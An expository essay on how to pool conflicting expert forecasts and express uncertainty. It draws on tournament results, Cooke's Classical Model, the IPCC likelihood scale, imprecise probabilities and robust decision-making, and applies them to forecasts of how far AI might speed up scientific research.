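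The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every forecast reflects part of the evidence. It is also convenient because the group gets the same answer whether it pools before or after hearing news. If everyone agrees that a result is three times more likely if the compressed century is coming than if it isn't, Bayes' rule triples each expert's odds, which also triples the pooled odds. The group reaches 31% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it reaches 49% if it pools first and 38% if it pools afterwards.

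One very confident forecaster can dominate the geometric mean. If the lowest forecast falls from 2% to 0.02%, the arithmetic mean barely moves (from 24% to 23%), but the geometric mean drops from 13% to 3%. A forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled result zero, whatever the other forecasts are. This sensitivity is desirable if the confident expert knows something decisive, but harmful if she is overconfident.

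The median protects against extreme forecasts by ignoring how extreme they are. The median above stays at 10% even if the highest forecast rises from 60% to 99%. This is useful in a large crowd where a few people misread the question. With three experts, the median is simply the middle forecast, so it discards most of what the other two know.

### What the tournaments found

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared rules for pooling forecasts from more than 1,300 people in a geopolitical tournament. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median, and a version that pushed the resulting probability closer to 0 or 1 was more accurate still.

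Forecasts on 847 resolved Metaculus questions show the same order, but the differences are small:

| Brier score (lower is better) | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule for combining forecasts. Even the worst rule with this weighting beat the best rule without it. An organiser may therefore gain more by reminding people to update their forecasts than by looking for a better rule.

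These results are a weak guide to forecasts about the speed of science, because most tournament questions resolve within months. When all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points. For the three experts above, they differ by 11 points, and no tournament has resolved enough ten-year questions about science to show which is better for forecasts like theirs.

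### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

Forecasters call this adjustment *extremizing*, and they usually do it by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. It can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two doctors both start by giving a diagnosis a 50% chance. Each then sees the result of a different, independent test, and each result is three times as likely if the diagnosis is correct as if it is wrong, so each doctor arrives at 75%. Someone who saw both results would multiply the odds by three twice and reach 9 to 1, or 90%. Every rule in the table gives 75%, but squaring the pooled odds gives the correct 90%. If both doctors had seen the same test result, 75% would have been correct and extremizing would have made the forecast overconfident.

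*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) builds its theory on the idea that forecasts differ because forecasters have different information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of forecasts does not behave as if it combined that information.

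It is much less clear how much to extremize. According to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, the best power for the geopolitical tournament was between 1.161 and 3.921. The lower power changes the pooled 13% above to 10%, and the higher one changes it to 0.06%. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and worsened a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

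Raising the odds to a power can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. It pushes the probability away from 50%, which makes sense only if the forecasters started there. Satopää and Ungar recommend pushing it away from the average outcome instead. Suppose the three experts would have given a compressed century only a 5% chance before looking at their own evidence. Their pooled 13% then means that the evidence is favourable on balance, so combining it should raise the probability. With a power of 2, pushing away from 50% lowers the 13% to 2%, while pushing away from 5% raises it to 30%.

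Extremizing is therefore justified when forecasters hold separate evidence, have not already adjusted to each other's views, and have answered enough similar questions to show how much to extremize. Forecasters of AI-driven science do hold some separate evidence, but they read one another constantly and nobody has the past data needed to choose the amount, so it is safer not to extremize.

### Cooke's test questions

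The rules so far treat all experts alike. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the organiser has or will soon have the answers. For each quantity, they usually give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

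Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that two scores determine each expert's weight. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy. An expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated should miss about one answer in ten. If five of ten fall outside her ranges, she is almost certainly overconfident, because that would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about once in 600 such tests. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by saying that a drug trial will take between a week and a century. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the method can exclude experts whose calibration is too poor.

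*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

Critics object to testing the method on the same calibration questions that set the weights, because this gives it an unfair advantage. Other researchers have therefore used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke (2013) discusses these attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. Splitting the questions also causes problems. If researchers leave out one question at a time, an expert who got that question badly wrong no longer loses weight for it, so she counts for more when the method is tested on that question. If they leave out half, a study with ten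 questions has only five left to set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of combining experts' forecasts. Relative to a plain average of the experts' medians, weighting experts by their performance on test questions improved predictions by 43%. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved them by 29%. Combining whole distributions with performance weights improved them by 58%. Organisers could therefore get half of that gain without test questions, by asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions instead of averaging medians. Cooke invented performance weighting, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

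For the speed of science, choosing the test questions would be the hardest part. Questions about how quickly recent trials enrolled patients would favour people like Knudsen, and questions about next year's benchmarks would favour people at AI companies, so whoever chose the mix would largely determine the forecast. One remedy is to test each group in its own field and use its answers only for that part of the forecast, as in the 10.6% calculation. Even then, people who score well on short-term questions may not do well on ten-year ones.

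### An average that nobody believes

Pooling can mislead even when the weights are right. Suppose one expert's median speedup is 1.3x and another's is 10x. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale, because speedups multiply, gives √(1.3 × 10), or about 3.6x. Both experts may consider a speedup near 3.6x very unlikely.

Suppose each is 90% sure that the true factor is within a factor of two of their median, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The sceptic's 90% range is then 0.65x to 2.6x, and the optimist's is 5x to 20x. The table compares two ways of combining their beliefs. Averaging takes the midpoint of the two medians and keeps the same spread. Mixing gives each expert's whole distribution half the weight:

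| Speedup factor | Sceptic | Optimist | Averaged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2x | 85% | under 0.1% | 8% | 42% |
| 2x to 5x | 15% | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| Above 5x | 0.1% | 95% | 22% | 48% |

Averaging puts 70% of the probability on a middle range to which neither expert gives more than 15%, so someone who planned around 3.6x would be preparing mainly for outcomes that both experts consider unlikely. The mixture keeps both peaks and shows the middle as the least likely outcome.

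The median of this mixture is also 3.6x, so mixing does not help a forecaster who reports only the median. Cooke and colleagues' result in favour of such medians comes from a wide range of expert panels, and it does not show that the median is a good summary when opinion has two peaks.

Sometimes the value in between is the best guess. Kelly's two thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees because each is slightly off, so 70 is a sensible estimate. The sceptic and the optimist more likely disagree because they have different theories about whether AI can find ways around slow experiments. If one theory is right, the answer is probably near one of their two forecasts rather than between them. The same distinction helps in choosing how to average the experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no event. Mixing their distributions gives the event the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, so that mean suits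 rival theories. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who share a theory but have different evidence.

### Ten experts with one source

Agreement among experts can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Presumably they had not all reached their views independently. Kelly concludes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

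A standard formula shows how much agreement loses when experts make the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts have a correlation of r (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 5.3 independent experts. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 1.8, and even a million experts would be worth no more than two.

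Forecasts about AI and science probably have highly correlated errors. Many forecasters rely on the same benchmarks and company reports, and for several months they could all cite the materials-science paper that MIT later disowned. If ten people had each raised their forecasts because of that paper, their agreement would have come from a single mistake. People who reason alike can also make the same errors without copying each other. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if two people are bound to respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement counts only once.

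A pooled forecast can also depend on how many experts from each field were invited. If nine AI researchers say 60% and one trial specialist says 2%, the arithmetic mean is 54%. Averaging within each field first, and then across the two fields, gives 31%. Weighting the fields equally is also a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

### One number or several

A single pooled number is a fair summary when the forecasters answered the same question and differ mainly by degree. Two checks can show whether that is so:

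- If forecasters gave ranges, the pooled number should lie inside most people's own 80% range, meaning between the values they give a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low. This should hold in each field or school of thought, as well as in the group as a whole.
- If they gave only probabilities, the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds should be close enough that nobody would act differently depending on which they used.

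The forecasts from Christensen's meteorologists pass, because every rule combines 55% and 45% into 50%. The sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts fail, because the combined forecast of 3.6x falls outside both of their 80% ranges, which are about 0.8x to 2.2x and 5.8x to 17x. The forecasts of 2%, 10% and 60% have a median of 10% and a mean of 24%, so they fail for anyone whose plans would change between those two figures.

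When conflicting forecasts form separate clusters, it is better to report each cluster's median, range and size, along with the assumption that sets it apart. The assumption matters because a handful of forecasts can fall into two clusters by chance. If nobody can identify such an assumption, it is safer to list the forecasts individually.

Someone who has to place a bet or set a budget may still need one probability. The best default is then the arithmetic mean of the camps' forecasts, as long as the report states each camp's weight and shows the separate forecasts beside the mean.

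## Stating the uncertainty in words and numbers

Anyone who publishes a single probability should also say how good the evidence behind it is, because the number alone doesn't show this. Take two coins. Someone has tossed one of them 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Nobody has ever tossed the other, and it may be bent. Asked for the chance of heads, most people would say 50% for both. Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The estimate for the well-tested coin should barely move, to about 50.5%, while the estimate for the other could jump to 92%. (Both figures come from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record.)

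Forecasts about science can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change them. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, a figure based on thousands of past cases. The three experts' conflicting forecasts for a compressed century also had a median of 10%, but a single surprising result could change that median substantially.

### The climate panel's two scales

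The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has had rules for this since its 2001 report. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to keep two judgements apart. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome, and each term has a fixed meaning:

| Term | Probability |
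|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Confidence* is how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so authors must also write down how they chose it. Confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80%. For example, we can say with high confidence that a drug entering human trials is very unlikely to win approval.

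Authors may use "about as likely as not" only for outcomes that the evidence puts near even odds, like heads on a well-tested coin, and not to mean that they have no idea. When one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. Someone could have high confidence that very capable AI would speed up drug design but low confidence that such AI will exist by 2035. A single rating for "AI will speed up drug design by 2035" would hide that difference.

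Mastrandrea and colleagues also match the precision of a statement to what is known. The examples in the right-hand column are not theirs, but they show how the scheme could apply to AI and science:

| What is known | What authors should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or hard to measure | Ratings for evidence and agreement, and what the quantity depends on | The speedup factor for science as a whole |
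| The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible | AI's effect on the number of papers |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, including in the main assumptions | The ceiling for a proof that only needs a computer check |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | The ceiling for a drug candidate |
| The probability of an event | The probability | Whether a drug entering trials will win approval |
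| A full distribution | Percentiles, including the extremes | How long a large heart trial takes to recruit patients |

Most public forecasts about AI and science concern the first row but use the language of the last two. If Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about a slowdown is right, the speedup factor could go either way. For such a quantity, authors should describe what would have to be true for each direction.

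### What readers hear

Fixed meanings for probability words help only if readers know them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers of IPCC reports also misjudge the panel's probability terms. For a 2014 paper, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities the terms conveyed in sentences from the reports. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the official meanings in all 17 languages tested.

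In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines and found that physical scientists were more familiar with the panel's guidance than the others.

Numbers remove ambiguity about probability, but people still disagree about what counts as high. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Many experts found this baffling, since 15% would be an enormous risk. Framing also matters, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. Readers may picture a compressed century happening if told it has a 20% chance, but stop thinking about it if told it has an 80% chance of not happening.

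Forecasters sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting it will make readers trust them less, but the effect seems to be small. In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Readers noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words ("there is some uncertainty") rather than as a numerical range.

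Those were facts about the present, but a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues is closer to forecasting. They showed a representative sample of Americans predictions of how far global warming would raise sea levels. Adding both a best case and a worst case made people trust scientists more, but adding only a worst case didn't. The gain disappeared when the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

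That last result is awkward for anyone forecasting the speed of science, because an honest forecaster who gives a range must also admit that nobody has measured what it depends on. This admission seems to prevent a gain in trust, but not to reduce trust below where it started. It is still worth making, because trust gained by hiding the weakest part of a forecast would not last if the forecast turned out wrong.

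### Giving a range instead of a number

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a forecaster can give a range of probabilities, called an *imprecise probability*. Someone who gives a compressed century a 5 to 40% chance means that the evidence rules out probabilities outside that range but doesn't single out any number inside it. This range describes how likely one event is, unlike a range of outcomes such as "a speedup between 2x and 9x", which describes how fast science will go.

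The philosopher James Joyce defended such ranges in a 2010 paper. His opponents say that a single number is enough, because the difference between the two coins shows up in how far each estimate moves after ten heads. Joyce answers that the 50% estimate for the unknown coin rests on a very detailed opinion. The usual way to get that estimate, which also gives 92% after ten heads, is to treat every possible bias of the coin as equally probable. That makes every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally probable too, so the chance of fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17 in 101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Nobody's evidence about an untested coin supports anything so exact. The calculation of the ceiling had the same problem, since spreading the probability evenly over the share of work AI can speed up gave a median of 6.5x and spreading it evenly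 over the ceiling gave 52x.

Evidence can raise a range and widen it at the same time. Suppose a result is three times as likely if the compressed century is coming as if it isn't. Applying Bayes' rule to each end of a 5% to 40% range gives 14% to 67%. The range widens from 35 points to 53 because a result that everyone reads the same way doesn't help determine which end was right to begin with. For that, the forecaster would have to test the assumption that separates the two ends. Someone who expresses total ignorance as 0 to 100% can never learn anything from Bayes' rule, because applying it never changes 0 or 100%.

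Adam Elga, who also defended equal weighting between peers, argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges lead to bad choices. His example uses two bets offered one right after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. Here it is with stakes that suit a range of 5 to 40%:

| | If the century is compressed | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $75 | Win $25 |
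| Bet B | Win $85 | Lose $15 |
| Both bets | Win $10 | Win $10 |

Refusing both bets means giving up a certain $10. A forecaster with a single probability never does this, because A is worth taking below 25% and B is worth taking above 15%. If she instead has a range from 5% to 40%, A has an expected gain of $20 at the low end and an expected loss of $15 at the high end, while B has an expected loss of $10 at the low end and an expected gain of $25 at the high end. If she may refuse any bet that has an expected loss somewhere in her range, she may refuse both. Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both, and concludes that the evidence must always support one exact number, even if we can't tell which.

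Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make sensible series of decisions. One way is to compare whole plans. Taking both bets beats refusing both by $10 at every probability in the range, so a forecaster who thinks ahead can rule out refusing both. Elga had anticipated this kind of reply. He says that once the forecaster has turned down A, only B is on offer, with the same prospects as if she had never heard of A, so he sees no reason why refusing A should oblige her to take B.

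People often stick to plans for this kind of reason, and doing so seems less strange than insisting that an untested coin has one correct probability. Elga's argument is strongest as a warning about how to act on a range, and it isn't a reason to reject 5 to 40% as a description of the evidence. A funder about to make a series of related grants can avoid the problem by choosing one plan, or one number within the range, beforehand.

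### Evidence for, evidence against, and the rest

Lohn (2026) offers a related method in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes about AI catastrophes. His example is a six-sided die with three sides you have seen, one with a star and two blank, and the question is how sure you can be of rolling a star.

- Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star supports 1/6. Lohn calls this *Belief*.
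- Two sides certainly don't, so a star is possible on up to 4/6 of rolls. He calls this *Plausibility*.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. It disappears once you have seen every side.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn describes two ways for an expert to arrive at a 25% chance of catastrophe. She might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Or she might have almost no evidence either way, with 0.1% for and 0.3% against, a ratio that also gives 25%. Plausibility, which is 100% minus the evidence against, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

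The method is less reliable for combining experts' judgements. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest of their judgement is ignorance, Lohn's combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is instead evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules he uses. He accepts that this is a serious shortcoming and that people have had less practice at estimating Belief than probability.

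His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is to ask every expert who gives a probability how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An expert on the compressed century might cite AI's recent results in mathematics as evidence for it and the length of clinical trials as evidence against it. Whether AI will find ways around slow experiments would mostly count as ignorance.

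### Are these probabilities fit for policy?

Some critics think governments should ignore certain probabilities altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all of them fail here:

- *Past cases.* Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers. There are no records of anything much like extinction caused by AI.
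- *Theory.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics links the size of an asteroid to how often one hits and how much damage it does. Nobody has such a theory for AI.
- *Personal judgement.* This can work if the forecaster has a good record, but the judgements differ wildly. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

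A good track record wouldn't help much either, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their estimate, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

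They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, rather than a hunch. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either, and that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the political argument.

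The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, is far more worried about AI than they are. But in *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) says she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her worries do. She compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because fixed rules protect everyone from biased judges. Scientific norms such as peer review also exclude some good evidence, but they let people with very different starting points agree on a body of facts. Cotra suspects that a government that loosened those norms would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws.

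Cotra objects that the norms are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. His argument was speculative, and she thinks people should stop using "speculative" to mean "safe to dismiss". With AI, there may not be eighty years to reach a consensus. She cites METR's trials of programming tools, which became harder to run as the tools improved. Still, she hopes researchers can agree on enough facts in time to support serious technical standards.

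Arrhenius is a favorable example because we remember the speculations that came true. He also had a physical theory and measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, so his estimate would have passed Narayanan and Kapoor's second test. The example shows that a consensus can lag far behind a good argument, but it doesn't help us much to tell good arguments from bad ones early on.

Their criticisms apply only partly to forecasts about science. No one has seen a compressed century, but there are past cases for many of its parts, such as how long trials take and how often drugs fail. There is also some theory, such as Amdahl's law, which gives an exact ceiling on the overall speedup once someone supplies the share of time that AI can speed up. That share has the most influence on the answer, but it is the weakest part of the forecast because it is still mostly a matter of judgement.

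Comparing forecasters takes far fewer questions when the events are not rare. Suppose each event in a set has a 30% chance, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 10%. About 60 independent questions would be enough to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, though nobody has 60 resolved ten-year questions about science.

The political argument also has less force. Spending public money on faster trials needs justifying, but it restricts freedom less than a ban on publishing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects for lower-stakes decisions, but they complain that the questions are often too easy to satisfy. On one Metaculus question, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance to machines matching human intelligence before 2040, but the criteria were about passing graduate exams. A forecast of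 "ten times more discoveries" could also be too easy to satisfy if it counted papers.

### How an official report words the question

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments an official statement on AI's effect on AI research, though not on science as a whole. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, provided guidance for the report. The relevant passage is headed "It is unclear how much AI-assisted research automation will accelerate AI R&D".

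The paper gives the results of METR's pilot survey, which asked whether AI progress would become three times faster. It also mentions reasons for doubt, such as the time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm works. Elsewhere it reports "little expert consensus" on how capabilities will develop and says there is minimal empirical understanding of feedback loops in AI research.

This is better than most public statements, because it reports the disagreement in numbers and separates forecasts with and without a further assumption. But it is vague on important points. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI beat human researchers on month-long projects, but only the superforecasters moved to 18%, and the experts' median hardly changed. They call the survey a pilot without mentioning that it had 18 participants. They also write that decades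 of progress "could" happen in years, without saying how likely that is.

The report also presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030, each with a precedent. Airliners, for instance, stopped getting faster around 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster and faster for two decades. The report calls all four scenarios plausible but gives none of them a probability, so a planner could read "plausible" as 2% or 40%. Such a varied group may not have been able to agree on more, since Kapoor was one of the writers and Acemoglu and Narayanan were senior advisers.

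Following the IPCC's rules, the passage might read: "If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, AI progress could become three times as fast before 2029. In a pilot survey, eight experts gave this a median chance of 20.5% and ten superforecasters 18%. Without that assumption, their medians were 20% and 8%. The evidence is limited."

A statement like this also needs a date. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% reliability, and that tasks of several hours might follow by 2027. In May 2026, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was already just over three hours.

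### A procedure for stating the ceiling

A forecaster can state how fast AI might make research go in five steps:

1. *Name the field and the measure.* The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) credits AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories with making materials discovery more than ten times faster. This is much better than "AI is making science ten times faster", because it names a field and a setting. A reader would still want to know what counted as a discovery and what the laboratories were compared with.
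2. *State what people have observed so far, with a date.* If nobody has measured the thing in question, say that, and don't substitute something easier to measure.
3. *Give a range that depends on a stated condition*, such as how much of the work AI will be able to speed up.
4. *Name the assumption behind the top of the range.* The highest figure usually depends on one claim that many experts would dispute.
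5. *Say what would change the range*, and preferably by when.

Here is how it works for "AI will compress a century into a decade", applied to biology:

As of late 2026, nobody has measured whether AI shortens the time from a biological question to an answer that other laboratories have confirmed, though scientists in one survey reported saving about seven hours a week. If AI could eventually speed up the work that takes 70% to 99% of the time from question to confirmed answer, the maximum overall speedup would be between 3.3x and 100x. These percentages are a judgement. Evidence is limited, and agreement among experts is low. A maximum of 10x or more requires at least 90%, which assumes that AI will find ways around most slow experiments. The bottom of the range should be raised if simulations have replaced many animal studies by 2032, and the top should be lowered if those studies are still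 as common and as slow as they are now.

The new sentence states what would have to be true for 10x to be possible, whereas the original presented 10x as certain. It covers only how long one discovery takes, so a forecaster who is forecasting the *number* of discoveries also needs to state how many projects could run at the same time and who would pay for them.

"AI cannot speed science up by much" sounds more modest, but it is just as overconfident. "Cannot" is a claim about every future AI system, and "science" covers fields with very different bottlenecks. In mathematics, where AI has already proved theorems that people had sought for decades, the sentence is very hard to defend. It has more merit for drug development:

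As of 2026, a drug candidate takes about 12 years to reach patients. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug designed by AI. If AI made every step instant except a five-year trial, the maximum speedup would be 2.4x. If regulators accepted an early marker of success after two years, the maximum would be 6x. The higher figure assumes that the marker reliably predicts how patients do later. If a trial showed that the marker improved but the patients did not, the maximum would return to 2.4x. These times come from remarks by two people in the industry, so the evidence is limited.

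Whether a 2.4x speedup counts as "much" depends on the reader, but a patient who gets a drug after five years instead of twelve would probably think it does.

Both statements are too long for a headline. A short version of the second might read, "AI could make drug development at most two to six times faster, depending on whether trials can get shorter." It needs the words "at most" because readers easily mistake an upper limit for a prediction. It also helps to include a less extreme case, such as the 2.7x to 9.2x speedup in the biology example if AI did its share of the work only ten times faster.

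### False balance and "nobody knows"

A range can look like *false balance*, in which a writer quotes an optimist and a sceptic and treats their claims as equally well supported. "Some experts expect AI to speed up science tenfold, while others expect little effect" is accurate, but it doesn't separate claims about different fields and dates, for which the evidence is very different. The evidence is strongly against AI having already made biology ten times faster, since Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of speed even in its own research. It is also strongly against the view that AI has done nothing for mathematics. Of these examples, only the forecast for biology in 2036 justifies a very wide range, because the evidence is thin on both sides.

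If one expert has measured how long trials take and another is guessing, a fair statement should lean towards the one who measured, so the midpoint between two experts is not automatically neutral.

Writing "nobody knows" has the opposite fault of saying too little. It is true of the speedup factor for 2036, but it leaves out a good deal that we know about what the factor depends on, above all the share of research time that AI can't shorten. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to explain the governing factors and name the indicators to watch, even when a quantity is too uncertain for any number. A funder can then pay someone to measure how much of a typical project is spent waiting.

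A forecaster who gives every field a speedup range of 1x to 100x is also saying "nobody knows." To check whether her range means anything, she can ask what result in the next five years would make her publish a different one. If she can't think of one, she should look again at why the slowest step in the field takes so long.

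## Deciding when the forecasts do not agree

Careful wording won't resolve the disagreement between forecasts, and research funders have to spend this year's budget anyway. But people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on a forecast. For example, two walkers who put the chance of rain at 30% and 80% may both pack a light raincoat.

### Deep uncertainty

In *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) define *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, one or more of the following:

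- *The model*, meaning how causes lead to effects. Forecasters of AI-driven science disagree about whether AI will find ways around slow experiments.
- *The probabilities.* The three experts in the pooling example gave a compressed century chances of 2%, 10% and 60%.
- *The value of the outcomes.* Some people would celebrate a proof that nobody understands, and others would hardly count it as progress.

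Decision makers usually agree on assumptions first and then work out which option is best. This works well where there are good records, as in car insurance. Kalra and colleagues show how it can fail, using the example of a $20 billion plan to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. A first estimate puts the benefit at $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily the analyst discounts the future. Other defensible assumptions about storms, damage and side effects put it anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion. People who already know whether they want the flood defences can therefore press for the assumptions that suit them. A company that sells AI tools to laboratories likewise has an incentive to argue that AI can speed up most research.

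Kalra and colleagues recommend testing each option under many assumptions before seeking agreement on what to do. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when the future is this uncertain. Good predictions are still worth using. For example, a funder who wants to know how many drug candidates will fail should use the records of past trials.

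### A funder with three options

Here is an invented example. A research funder can spend its money on AI tools, on laboratories and clinical trials, or half on each. It considers three scenarios, and the table shows how much useful research each option would produce, in arbitrary units:

| | AI stalls | AI helps, but experiments limit progress | AI replaces much experimental work |
|---|---|---|---|
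| AI tools | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Laboratories and trials | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Split | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The split is never the best option in hindsight, but it is always close to the best. It is also worth more than the average of the other two options, because AI tools help laboratories choose better experiments.

The standard method is to choose the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the three scenarios are equally likely, AI tools are worth (1 + 4 + 12)/3, or 5.7. Laboratories are worth 6.3 and the split is worth 7.

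The funder doesn't need exact probabilities to use this method. Call the probability of the third scenario p. Compared with laboratories, the split produces 1 unit less in each of the first two scenarios and 4 more in the third:

advantage over laboratories = 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 20%. Compared with AI tools, the split produces at least 3 units more in the first two scenarios and 3 less in the third:

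advantage over AI tools ≥ 3(1 − p) − 3p = 3 − 6p

This is positive whenever p is below 50%. The split therefore has the highest expected value for any p between 20% and 50%, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between the other two scenarios. Someone with an imprecise probability of 25% to 45% can choose the split without narrowing the range.

People with very different expectations can also choose it together:

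| | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI stalls | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that AI helps, but experiments limit progress | 15% | 50% |
| Chance that AI replaces much experimental work | 25% | 45% |
| Expected value of AI tools | 4.20 | 7.45 |
| Expected value of laboratories and trials | 5.60 | 7.00 |
| Expected value of the split | 5.85 | 8.25 |

The sceptic thinks a stall is twelve times as likely as the optimist does, yet both prefer the split. This agreement depends on AI tools and laboratories being worth more together. If the split were always worth the midpoint of the other two options, its expected value would be the midpoint of theirs, so it could never beat both.

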